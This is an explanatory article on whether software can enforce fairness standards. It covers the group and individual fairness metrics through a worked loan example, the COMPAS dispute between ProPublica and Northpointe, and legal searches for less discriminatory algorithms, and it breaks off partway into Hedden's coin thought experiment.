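# Whether AI systems can reliably enforce fairness, privacy and anti-bias standards

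## The formal definitions of fairness and the dispute over COMPAS

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research, mostly within computer science, that studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people and how to keep those decisions from discriminating. Lenders use statistical software to decide who gets credit, employers use it to sort job applications, and some American courts consult it when deciding whether to release a defendant. Many organisations and governments now also want software to keep decisions fair, personal data private and the output of AI systems free of bias. Whether software can do that reliably depends first on what "fair" means, and researchers have proposed many precise definitions that conflict with one another. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace this disagreement to the 1960s and 1970s, when specialists in educational and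 employment testing proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that they could not all be met at once.

### Four tasks and three roles

Enforcing a standard involves four separate tasks. The first is to specify the standard, such as a rule that no racial group's approval rate at a bank may fall below a set fraction of another's. The second is to measure the bank's decisions against it. The third is to act when the figures fall short, by changing the model, overruling a decision or switching the system off. The fourth is to verify the result, which means giving people outside the bank good reason to believe its figures.

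Most work on fairness software concerns measurement. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the usual routine as picking a metric, computing it as a single number on test data and comparing that number with a fixed threshold. This routine doesn't cover how to specify fairness or how to act on the result. Ferrara also thinks it measures badly because a single number hides sampling error, so auditors who rely on it raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones.

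AI can enter this work in three roles. It can be the decision system itself, bound by a rule, such as a credit model whose developers adjust it until its refusals satisfy a fairness condition. It can monitor other systems, as when a language model acts as an AI judge, reading a chatbot's answers and blocking those it scores as biased. Or it can be an auditor, which tests a system that somebody else built. Reliability means something different in each role. A decision system is reliable if it still satisfies the rule for next year's applicants. A monitor is reliable if it misses few violations and raises few false alarms. An auditor is reliable if its findings withstand challenges from the company that built the system, which depends on access and independence as much as on accuracy.

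### A lender and two groups of applicants

A protected attribute is a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Formal definitions of fairness do not determine which attributes are protected. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) take that choice as given in any problem, whichever definition the analyst adopts.

In an invented example, a lender uses a tool that predicts whether applicants will default, and it refuses everyone the tool flags. Groups A and B each send in 1,000 applications. The base rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who would default, is 50% in group A (500 applicants) and 20% in group B (200 applicants). A positive result means the tool flags the applicant and the lender refuses the loan. A true positive is a flagged applicant who would default, and a false positive is a flagged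 applicant who would repay. The negatives are the applicants the tool clears.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, refused (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay, refused (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Would default, approved (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay, approved (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |

The lender in this example knows more than a real lender would. Analysts judge whether a prediction was right by comparing it with the recorded outcome, called the ground truth, and a real lender has no recorded outcome for the people it turned away.

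Whether this tool is fair depends on the measure used, though all the measures here are calculated from the same eight numbers. Of the applicants it flags, 80% would default in either group (400 of 500 in group A, and 160 of 200 in group B), so a refusal is equally well founded in both. It also catches 80% of defaulters in each group. But an applicant who would have repaid has a 20% risk of refusal in group A (100 of 500) and a 5% risk in group B (40 of 800). The lender also approves 50% of group A and 80% of group B.

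### Unequal treatment, unequal results and the four-fifths rule

Anti-discrimination law has two concepts that might apply here. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that burdens one group more, without sufficient justification.

Deleting applicants' group membership from a lender's data seldom rules out disparate treatment, because other entries on the form reveal the group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call these entries redundant encodings in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A postcode in a segregated city is one example. Equal results also do not prove equal treatment. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The two biases cancel out in the totals, but individual members of the group still face a different decision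 logic from everyone else.

American employment regulators have a numerical test for disparate impact. Under the 1978 guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". The rule covers hiring and promotion, not lending, but computer scientists have borrowed it for all kinds of decisions. The loan tool fails the test because its ratio is 50/80 = 0.625, which is below 0.8.

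Under those guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for instance by showing that it predicts job performance. An employer with two equally valid procedures should use the one with less adverse impact. The threshold is also flexible, since a smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on very few people. Software can calculate the ratio of selection rates instantly, but assessing validity and alternatives requires evidence beyond those rates. The test may also soon lose official backing, since the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on disparate impact, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

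To pass the rule, the lender would have to approve 640 applicants in group A, 140 more than now. If it chose them at random from the people it currently refuses, 112 of the 140 would default. It could also pass by approving only 625 applicants in group B, 175 fewer than now, which would not help anyone in group A. The result also depends on whether one compares approvals or refusals. Suppose another lender approves 95% of group A and 98% of group B. The ratio of approval rates is 0.97, so it passes easily, but it refuses group A two and a half times as often as group B (5% against 2%). The ratio of refusal rates is the same in the failing example (50% against 20%).

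### The group metrics

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats two or more groups. Four metrics are the most common in the literature. In the formulas below, Y = 1 means that the applicant would default, Ŷ = 1 means that the tool flags the applicant, and G is the applicant's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the tool flags. The condition after the bar limits which people are counted.

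**Demographic parity** holds when the tool flags the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The loan tool flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails demographic parity. This metric needs the least data, only decisions and group membership, because it ignores whether applicants would have repaid, and critics object to that omission. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a business that satisfies parity by choosing the wrong members of a protected group, possibly to justify excluding the group later. In the loan example, the lender could approve 500 applicants from each group, choosing group B's from those the tool cleared and group A's at random. Approval rates would match, but half of group A's borrowers would default, against 5% of group B's, and the lender could cite the losses as a reason to stop lending to group A.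 Hardt and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen without malice when a developer has little data on one group. They also object that, where default rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that flags all the defaulters and nobody else.

**Equalised odds**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as the replacement, compares like with like. Among people who would default, the tool must flag the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would repay:

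P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The formula compares the two groups' true positive rates when y = 1 and their false positive rates when y = 0. A perfect predictor always passes both tests because it makes no errors in either group. The loan tool passes the first, since it flags 80% of defaulters in each group, but fails the second, since it flags 20% of repayers in one group and 5% in the other.

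Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which covers only the people with the favourable outcome. In their loan example the favourable outcome is repayment, so equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group. The invented lender approves 80% of such people in group A and 95% in group B, which violates equal opportunity. Yet its true positive rates are equal, because the invented example codes default as the positive outcome. A specification therefore has to state which outcome counts as positive. Otherwise a company could choose the coding that passes and truthfully report "equal true positive rates", even though it would fail the same test under the other coding.

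**Predictive parity** starts from the decision and looks at how often it was right. Among the people flagged, the same share of each group must turn out to have the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The loan tool passes, at 80% in both groups.

**Calibration within groups** extends the idea to tools that give a score S instead of a yes or no. A given score must mean the same probability of the outcome in every group:

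P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version in which the score must also be the true probability, so about 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. They want this because, if a score of 0.3 meant one thing for men and another for women, people using the scores would have an incentive to treat men and women with the same score differently.

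The loan example gives only flags, but one can treat "flagged" and "cleared" as a score with two values. Calibration then fails, because although a flag means an 80% chance of default in either group, clearance means a 20% chance in group A (100 of 500) and a 5% chance in group B (40 of 800). The 20% and 5% happen to match the false positive rates, though they describe different people. Conversely, Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a well-calibrated score with many values can fail predictive parity at a given cut-off, because the two groups may have different mixes of scores above it.

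Matsui Smola and Smola sort these metrics into three families. Independence covers demographic parity, where the score or decision must not vary by group. Separation covers equalised odds, where it must not vary by group among people with the same outcome. Sufficiency covers calibration, where the outcome must not vary by group among people with the same score; predictive parity makes a similar comparison among people above a cut-off. When base rates differ between groups, no useful score short of a perfect one can satisfy more than one of the three.

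Software can also repair a violation of equalised odds without retraining the model, as Hardt and colleagues show. Their method starts from the joint distribution of decision, outcome and group, which consists of eight numbers when all three are binary. It then solves a small linear program to find the adjusted rule that costs the lender least. That rule may decide some cases at random. In the loan example, one repair that satisfies equalised odds, though not necessarily the cheapest, is to approve a random 4% of the group B applicants whom the tool flags and refuse a random 16% of those it clears. Repayers in group B then face a 20% risk of refusal, the same as in group A, and the lender still refuses 80% of the defaulters in both groups.

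This repair raises the number of people in group B who would have repaid but are refused a loan from 40 to 160, and nobody in group A gains. Only half of those refused in group B would have defaulted, so predictive parity no longer holds. A more appealing repair would lower the share of group A's repayers who are refused from 20% to 5% while still catching 80% of its defaulters. Reassigning the existing flags cannot achieve this, so the lender would need information that predicts default more accurately in group A. Hardt and colleagues see this as a merit of their condition, since it gives the decision-maker a motive to collect better data on the group for which its model works badly. Their repair also requires the lender to know each applicant's group when making the decision, and a ban on disparate treatment is meant to exclude the use of that information.

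### Fairness to one person

An auditor can check every group metric using a table of how many people fall into each category. But comparisons between groups may not matter to an applicant who was refused a loan they would have repaid. Two other definitions concern individuals, and each requires something that a table of counts can't provide.

Dwork and colleagues define individual fairness as the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Their formal version has two parts. A classifier M gives each person x a probability for each possible outcome, for example a 70% chance of approval. A similarity metric d gives each pair of people a distance between 0 (alike for the purposes of this decision) and 1 (entirely unlike). The classifier is fair if, for every pair x and y,

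D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision D is simply the difference between the two chances. If two applicants stand at a distance of 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. Subject to that limit, the lender may pursue profit as it likes, and Dwork and colleagues show that an efficient linear program can find its best permitted policy.

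Individual fairness is a stricter condition than it looks. Ordinary lending tools use a cut-off, so one applicant is certain to get a loan while a nearly identical one just below the line is certain to be refused. Their chances differ by 1, which individual fairness allows only between people who are as different as possible. To meet the condition near the cut-off, a lender would have to give applicants in the middle range a chance of approval instead of a fixed answer, and few lenders would want to explain that to a customer. A lender could also meet the condition easily by giving everyone the same chance, but that would be useless.

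The definition therefore depends on the similarity metric d. Someone has to decide how alike a nurse with an old unpaid debt and a builder with irregular income are for the purposes of a loan. Dwork and colleagues call the availability of such a metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They imagine that a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would stay public and open to revision. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, which shares an author with their paper, avoids the metric because a suitable one can be hard to find. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) tries to work with less information about the metric, and accepts that a nuanced one may require human input. It proves that sampling cannot guarantee the condition for every pair of people, so only a weaker guarantee is possible. Software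 can apply a similarity metric once it has one, but people still have to supply the hardest part of the specification.

Kusner and colleagues take a different route. Under their definition, counterfactual fairness, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. For an applicant in group A with recorded attributes X = x, the condition is

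P(Ŷ(G←A) = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ(G←B) = 1 | X = x, G = A)

where G←B means "with the group set to B". This is not the same as changing one box on the application form. The analyst first writes down a causal model, a set of equations stating which facts about a person influence which others. The calculation then has three steps. From the applicant's record, the analyst infers the background factors that the model treats as independent of the group, such as talent or temperament. Next, the analyst replaces the applicant's group in the equations. Finally, the analyst recomputes everything that the group influences, perhaps schooling, job and postcode, and with it the decision.

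Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but for reasons unrelated to driving, and they have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars without considering race will therefore overcharge members of this group. In a simple linear version of the example, the insurer can correct this by adding race to the model, which can then separate the two reasons for owning a red car.

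They also apply their definition to loan default, where it differs from all the group metrics. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away qualified people from group A, who then have less money and default more often. Group membership is then a cause of default. Even a perfect forecast of who will default would be unfair under this definition, since some of those people would have kept up their payments had they belonged to group B. The lender should base its decisions on factors that the prejudice did not affect, such as qualifications. If this kind of discrimination explained the whole difference between the base rates of 50% and 20% in the loan example, a lender that followed the rule strictly would refuse both groups at the same rate.

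That conclusion has led some researchers to doubt that the definition adds much. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) states this view in its title, and the University of Toronto's lecture notes, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, reach the same view of the strict version. A looser version lets the analyst declare some pathways legitimate, such as a person's own choice of subject at university, but somebody must decide which ones. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that the difficulty starts earlier, because anyone applying the definition must first choose which imagined worlds to compare and what makes one of them close to the actual world. An analyst cannot settle that choice from a lender's records. Two analysts with the same data and different causal diagrams can reach opposite verdicts on the same refusal, and the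 Toronto notes conclude that "you never" know the true diagram. Counterfactual fairness is probably the closest of these definitions to what people mean when they complain of discrimination, but it is also the hardest to automate.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the conflict between definitions moved from the technical literature into the news. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk tool from the company Northpointe. A defendant answers a long questionnaire, and the software returns scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of recidivism (committing another offence). Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Race is not an input. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial.

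ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the newsroom obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and analyzed them. The reporters began with 18,610 people, kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 matches found errors in 3.75%. They counted a person as a recidivist after a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. For the main comparison, they used the 7,214 people with a full two years of records and treated every score above "low" as a flag. The rates below come from their counts for Black and white defendants.

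| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those not flagged | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its case on the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend. White defendants who reoffended were far more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have not been flagged. In the terms above, COMPAS violates equalised odds, and both kinds of error disadvantage Black defendants.

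Northpointe analysed the same data and rejected the conclusion of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, the fifth row, because its flags were correct about equally often for Black and white defendants, and if anything slightly more often for Black defendants. Other critics, whose work Chouldechova reviews, found that COMPAS was also well calibrated. Her own plots for each score from 1 to 10 show that this is approximately true.

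ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures were both correct, but they used different denominators. The tool flagged 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica divided these numbers by all defendants of each race who did not reoffend (1,795 Black and 1,488 white), which gives 45% and 23%. Predictive parity, Northpointe's measure, divides them by all defendants of each race whom the tool flagged (2,174 Black and 854 white), which gives 37% and 41%. By ProPublica's measure, the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants about twice as often, while by Northpointe's, its flags were wrong slightly more often for white defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues also describe the dispute as one side testing the balance of errors and the other testing calibration. They and Chouldechova each proved that no imperfect score can satisfy both sides' conditions when base rates are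 unequal. In the vocabulary of the four tasks, ProPublica and Northpointe both measured competently but disagreed about the specification.

Some objections to ProPublica's work concerned its method, but they do not overturn the result. Critics held that a cut-off between 4 and 5 was too low and suggested flagging only scores above 7. Chouldechova found that a significant imbalance in the errors remains at that higher cut-off, and ProPublica reported that when only "high" scores counted as flags, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important problem in the two-year files ProPublica had compiled. The problem is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages, and it matters beyond the original story because a growing number of studies have used those files to test fairness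 definitions.

A weaker part of ProPublica's case was its regression, in which Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after controlling for prior crimes, age, sex and later reoffending. The regression controlled for whether people reoffended, but not for how likely they were to do so. A calibrated score could produce such a gap if the groups differed in underlying risk in ways the controls did not capture.

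Northpointe's defence holds for race but not for every protected attribute, so anyone who certifies a tool as "calibrated" has to specify for which groups. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who takes the score at face value will therefore overestimate a woman's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

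The effect of the unequal error rates depends on what happens to the people the tool flags as high risk. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives them a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Among people who do not reoffend, the average extra penalty for Black defendants equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference between the two groups' false positive rates. On ProPublica's figures, the false positive rates differ by about 21 percentage points, so if a flag adds twelve months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve on average about two and a half months more than their white counterparts. Chouldechova also notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. With the same error rates, that use would put white defendants at a disadvantage, because the 48% of white reoffenders whom COMPAS rated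 low risk would miss out on help.

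## The case that machines can enforce standards better than people

ProPublica could count COMPAS's errors because Broward County had kept a score for every defendant. A judge who relies on instinct leaves a record of each decision but not of the estimate behind it. The most optimistic position on machine enforcement starts from that difference. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) set it out most fully in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They argue that discrimination is easier to prove when an algorithm takes part in a decision than when people decide alone, as long as the law requires the algorithm's builders to keep the right records.

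### Why human motives are hard to prove

A claim of disparate treatment depends on why somebody made a decision. A manager accused of favouring men may lie about it, or may not know. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found people were less likely to help a stranger when others were nearby. When questioned afterwards, the subjects insisted that the other people had made no difference.

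Statistics can reveal bias across many employers without proving it in a particular case. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago invented CVs that were identical except for the name. CVs with white-sounding names drew 50% more interview calls than those with African-American-sounding names. But an applicant rejected by one of these employers could not have used that figure to prove that her name was the reason. In *McCleskey v. Kemp*, the US Supreme Court refused to overturn a death sentence on statistical evidence alone and asked for proof of discrimination in the particular case. Comparing an applicant with similar people often fails too, because a firm may have hired only ten people for a job in five years, while twenty qualifications could plausibly matter.

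### What an investigator can do with an algorithm

The argument involves two pieces of software, a screener and a trainer. The screener scores applicants, as the loan tool does when it flags likely defaulters, and the trainer produces the screener from records of past cases. People choose the outcome to predict, the inputs the trainer may use and the training procedure, including which past cases to use. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, an investigator can trace any disparity in the results either to one of these choices or to differences that existed between the groups before anyone applied.

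An investigator with access to the stored parts can test a screener in ways that nobody can test a hiring manager. She would learn little from reading the code, since in general one has to run a program to learn what it will do. But she can run the screener again on the same applicant with one entry changed, which is a narrower test than counterfactual fairness. She can also train her own screener from the firm's data, and if hers predicts far better, the firm may have built a poor one on purpose. Or she can give the trainer invented data in which Black applicants are more productive than white applicants, and see whether the resulting screener still ranks white applicants higher.

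The builders' choices are also evidence. An employer has to name an outcome before software can predict it. If the employer chose punctual attendance and claims to value it most, years of performance reviews and promotions may contradict that claim. Software can also quantify a business-necessity defence by ranking applicants under tighter and looser limits on the disparity and calculating how much performance the firm would lose under each. The 112 defaults among 140 extra approvals in the loan example are a crude figure of this kind.

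Kleinberg and colleagues attach conditions to their argument. Their method suits systems whose data and training software stay fixed and stored, but search engines and online advertising systems retrain constantly and may keep no snapshot. Vendors that sell algorithms to public agencies also resist disclosure to protect their trade secrets. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. The benefits they describe would therefore depend heavily on good regulation.

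### The bail study

Some of the evidence for this position comes from bail decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges in New York City, who decide after an arrest whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted who would fail to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. The study calls this outcome "crime" in its headline figures, so those figures are mainly about missed court dates.

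Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have turned up in court, just as a lender cannot observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The main simulation assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But judges may notice things the records omit, so the researchers added a check that avoids this assumption. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were on record, and used the model to pick which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. The model's picks prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' decisions did.

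In the main simulation, releasing defendants by predicted risk cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Black and Hispanic defendants made up about nine in ten of those jailed, so they stood to gain most from a smaller jail population. Another simulated rule, which released every racial group at the same rate, still cut crime by about 23%. Demographic parity therefore reduced the benefit by less than two percentage points, though the loss can be large in other settings.

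These gains were simulated on old cases, and a judge who sees the score may overrule it. The study is still good evidence that a model could rank defendants by risk better than judges did. It also measures missed court dates, a cleaner outcome than the new arrests in the COMPAS data, because arrests depend partly on where the police patrol and missed court dates mostly do not.

### Enforcing a metric before, during and after training

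Once people have chosen a fairness metric, engineers can enforce it at three stages.

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. In the loan example, 700 of the 2,000 applicants, or 35%, would default. Suppose the lender trains a new model on their records, counting each defaulter in group A as 0.7 of a person and each repayer as 1.3. In group B, each defaulter counts as 1.75 and each repayer as about 0.81. Both groups then appear to default at 35%, so the model gains less accuracy from using postcodes and other stand-ins for group membership. But the real rates are 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The lender gives up calibration, because a model trained on the weighted records will tend to underestimate risk in group A and overestimate it in group B. Balanced data also doesn't guarantee balanced decisions, so the lender still has to measure those.

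The second stage is training itself. Normally the trainer looks for the model with the fewest errors. Engineers can make it minimise a sum instead:

error rate + λ × (gap between the groups' refusal rates)

The loan tool misjudges 280 of 2,000 applicants, an error rate of 14%, and its refusal rates differ by 30 percentage points. Suppose another model has an error rate of 16% and a gap of 10 points. With λ at 0.05, the error rate plus λ times the gap is 0.155 for the original and 0.165 for the alternative, so the trainer keeps the original. With λ at 0.2, the totals are 0.20 and 0.18, so it switches. The two models tie at λ = 0.1, where the lender accepts one extra point of error for every ten points off the gap. Engineers can also set a hard limit, such as a gap of at most five points, and look for the most accurate model within it. Either way, someone has to decide how much accuracy to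 give up for a smaller gap.

The last stage comes after training, when the lender changes the cut-offs but not the model. This is the approach of Hardt, Price and Srebro. If the lender wants to equalise only one error rate, a separate cut-off for each group is usually enough. Equalising both is harder, because moving a cut-off changes both rates together. The tool refuses 20% of repayers and 80% of defaulters in group A, and 5% and 80% in group B. If the tool also gave a detailed score, the lender could tighten group B's cut-off until it refused 20% of repayers there too. But it would then refuse more of group B's defaulters, perhaps 93%, and that rate would no longer match group A's.

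That is why the repair described earlier overrode some of the tool's answers in group B at random. Each cut-off gives a group one pair of error rates, and there may be no useful pair that both groups can reach with cut-offs alone. Choosing at random between two or more rules gives the pairs in between. This method meets the metric exactly, but two identical applicants can get different answers.

All three methods require data on group membership, and the last uses it in the decision itself. Kleinberg and colleagues argue in a 2019 article that using it this way can be beneficial. Suppose managers' ratings predict future sales well for men, but every woman gets the lowest rating. An algorithm without data on sex has to treat the ratings as equally informative for everyone, so it underrates the women. With that data, it can ignore the ratings for women. Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated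 college admissions and found that including race allowed a college to admit substantially more Black students without lowering average grades.

The law often forbids changes that would make an algorithm fairer. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending (2025)* reports an audit of an online lender that earned less on loans to Black borrowers than on loans to other racial groups, and less on loans to men than on loans to women. This suggests that the algorithm favoured Black borrowers and men. Adding race and gender to the risk model would have corrected the error but broken fair lending law.

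### The search for less discriminatory alternatives

Another method leaves group membership out of the decision altogether. In American disparate impact cases over lending, hiring or housing, a firm that has justified its practice can still lose if the plaintiff shows an alternative that serves the same purpose with less disparity. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, connect this rule with what computer scientists call model multiplicity. For almost any prediction task, many models are about equally accurate, but they make their mistakes on different people. The loan tool might have an alternative like this one:

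| | Original tool | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants misjudged, of 2,000 | 280 | 280 |
| Approved in group A | 50% | 62% |
| Approved in group B | 80% | 76% |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Repayers refused | 140 | 100 |
| Defaulters approved | 140 | 180 |

The alternative is exactly as accurate and passes the four-fifths rule. The lender needs group data to compare the two models, but neither model uses the data to judge an applicant. Black and colleagues think this makes the search legal, whereas training a model to equalise selection rates might not be. They would require firms to do the searching, because plaintiffs rarely have the data and developers already train many models to find the most accurate one. Recording each model's disparity adds little work.

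The last two rows of the table show where a firm will object. The alternative approves 40 more people who will default, and a default usually costs a lender more than a repaid loan earns. An equally accurate model can therefore be worse for business, and a real search has already broken down over a similar question because the parties had no agreed standard for choosing an alternative. Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. It then tried every subset of the model's inputs, adjusted the training settings, and found several models with less disparity. Their performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's score, so the monitor considered them good enough. Upstart replied that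 the monitor's approach would unacceptably compromise accuracy, and declined to adopt it. The search had taken most of two years, and the company had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

Firms might also say that no alternative exists. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) tests that defence mathematically. It scores a lender by the share of repayers the lender approves minus a multiple of the share of defaulters the lender approves. With a multiple of 1, the loan tool scores 1,160/1,300 − 140/700 = 0.69. A rule with perfect foresight could refuse all the defaulters and also 300 repayers in group B. It would then refuse half of each group, so the disparity would be zero, and it would score 1,000/1,300 = 0.77. The paper proves that whenever a lender scores 0.77 or less, some rule with no disparity does at least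 as well. Only a lender scoring above 0.77 could argue that the trade-off is unavoidable. A better rule than the loan tool therefore exists, but the rule in the proof uses outcomes that no lender knows in advance. Finding the least discriminatory rule is also computationally intractable in general, although the paper proves that a firm with full information could get close to it efficiently.

The bigger difficulty is that a gain on old data may disappear on new applicants. Given enough freedom, a plaintiff can nearly always construct a model that beats the firm's on the records in court, even if it has merely memorised them. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to judge how the alternative could reasonably be expected to perform in future, and that no formula can decide this. In their own tests, they chose the model with the smallest disparity on one set of data from up to 100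 retrained models, then measured it on another set. On a dataset about income, the gap in selection rates fell by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model, and performance sometimes improved too. On a much smaller credit dataset, where the gap was tiny to begin with, no reduction was statistically significant. There the search picked the model that turned out best less than 2% of the time, compared with 1% for a random pick from 100. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves fairer, and Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing it for that.

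Firms also need to know when they may stop searching for a less discriminatory model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, compare the cost of training another model with the value of the expected gain. If it costs $100 to train one, and the firm values each percentage point off the gap at $10,000, the firm should stop once the next model is expected to reduce the gap by less than 0.01 points. Their algorithm uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on that expected gain. The limit holds with high probability whenever the firm chooses to stop, and the firm can show it to a court. In tests on credit and housing data, gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten.

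Such a certificate covers only the training setup the firm chose. If all 60 models use the same inputs and the same type of algorithm, it doesn't show what other inputs might have achieved. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms (2025)* proposes searching across types of model as well as within one, with mortgage lending as its case study. Since retraining alone so quickly stops producing further reductions, larger ones probably have to come from changes like these.

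### Who inspects, and against what standard

An algorithm is easier to police than a manager only if someone has the right to inspect it and a standard to apply. That standard has to cover the method of measurement as well as the metric. *One Model Many Scores (2023)* used American census data to predict who has public health coverage, and found that evaluation choices alone could widely change the same model's fairness score. A company free to make those choices after seeing the results could pick a flattering score.

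Lending is the best place to see what access achieves, because American lenders have for decades used software to make credit decisions under a legal duty not to discriminate. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders do this work. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending unit. Lenders sort possible inputs into green, yellow and red lists, and examine most closely the models that decide who gets a loan and at what price. Beyond this minimum, firms vary widely in how they test and search.

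Black and colleagues found that lenders do this work mainly because they are supervised. Financial regulators can examine a bank without suspecting anything and order it to correct what they find. The EEOC, by contrast, almost always waits for a worker to complain, and a rejected applicant seldom knows how an employer's software ranked her. This supports the optimists' view that software is open to inspection, but it also shows how much depends on inspectors' legal powers, which can shrink. After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the regulators that examine lenders, removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Courts have consistently read the Act itself as prohibiting disparate impact, so the legal duty may survive. Lenders can still run the same tests, but they have less reason to expect the Bureau's examiners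 to ask for them.

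## The case that one fairness metric is the right one

An examiner with full access to a lender's software still has to know which fairness metric to enforce. The loan tool passes predictive parity but fails equalised odds, and no imperfect tool can pass both when base rates differ. Some philosophers and computer scientists reply that this conflict matters only if fairness requires both metrics. If fairness requires only one, the examiner can enforce it and treat the rest as background information. The two main candidates are calibration within groups and some form of balance between false positives and false negatives.

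### Hedden's coins

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) defends calibration with a thought experiment. Each person receives a random weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The predictor ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

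Hedden puts 20 people in room A, 12 with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. He assumes the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads, among coins that land tails | 30% | 40% |
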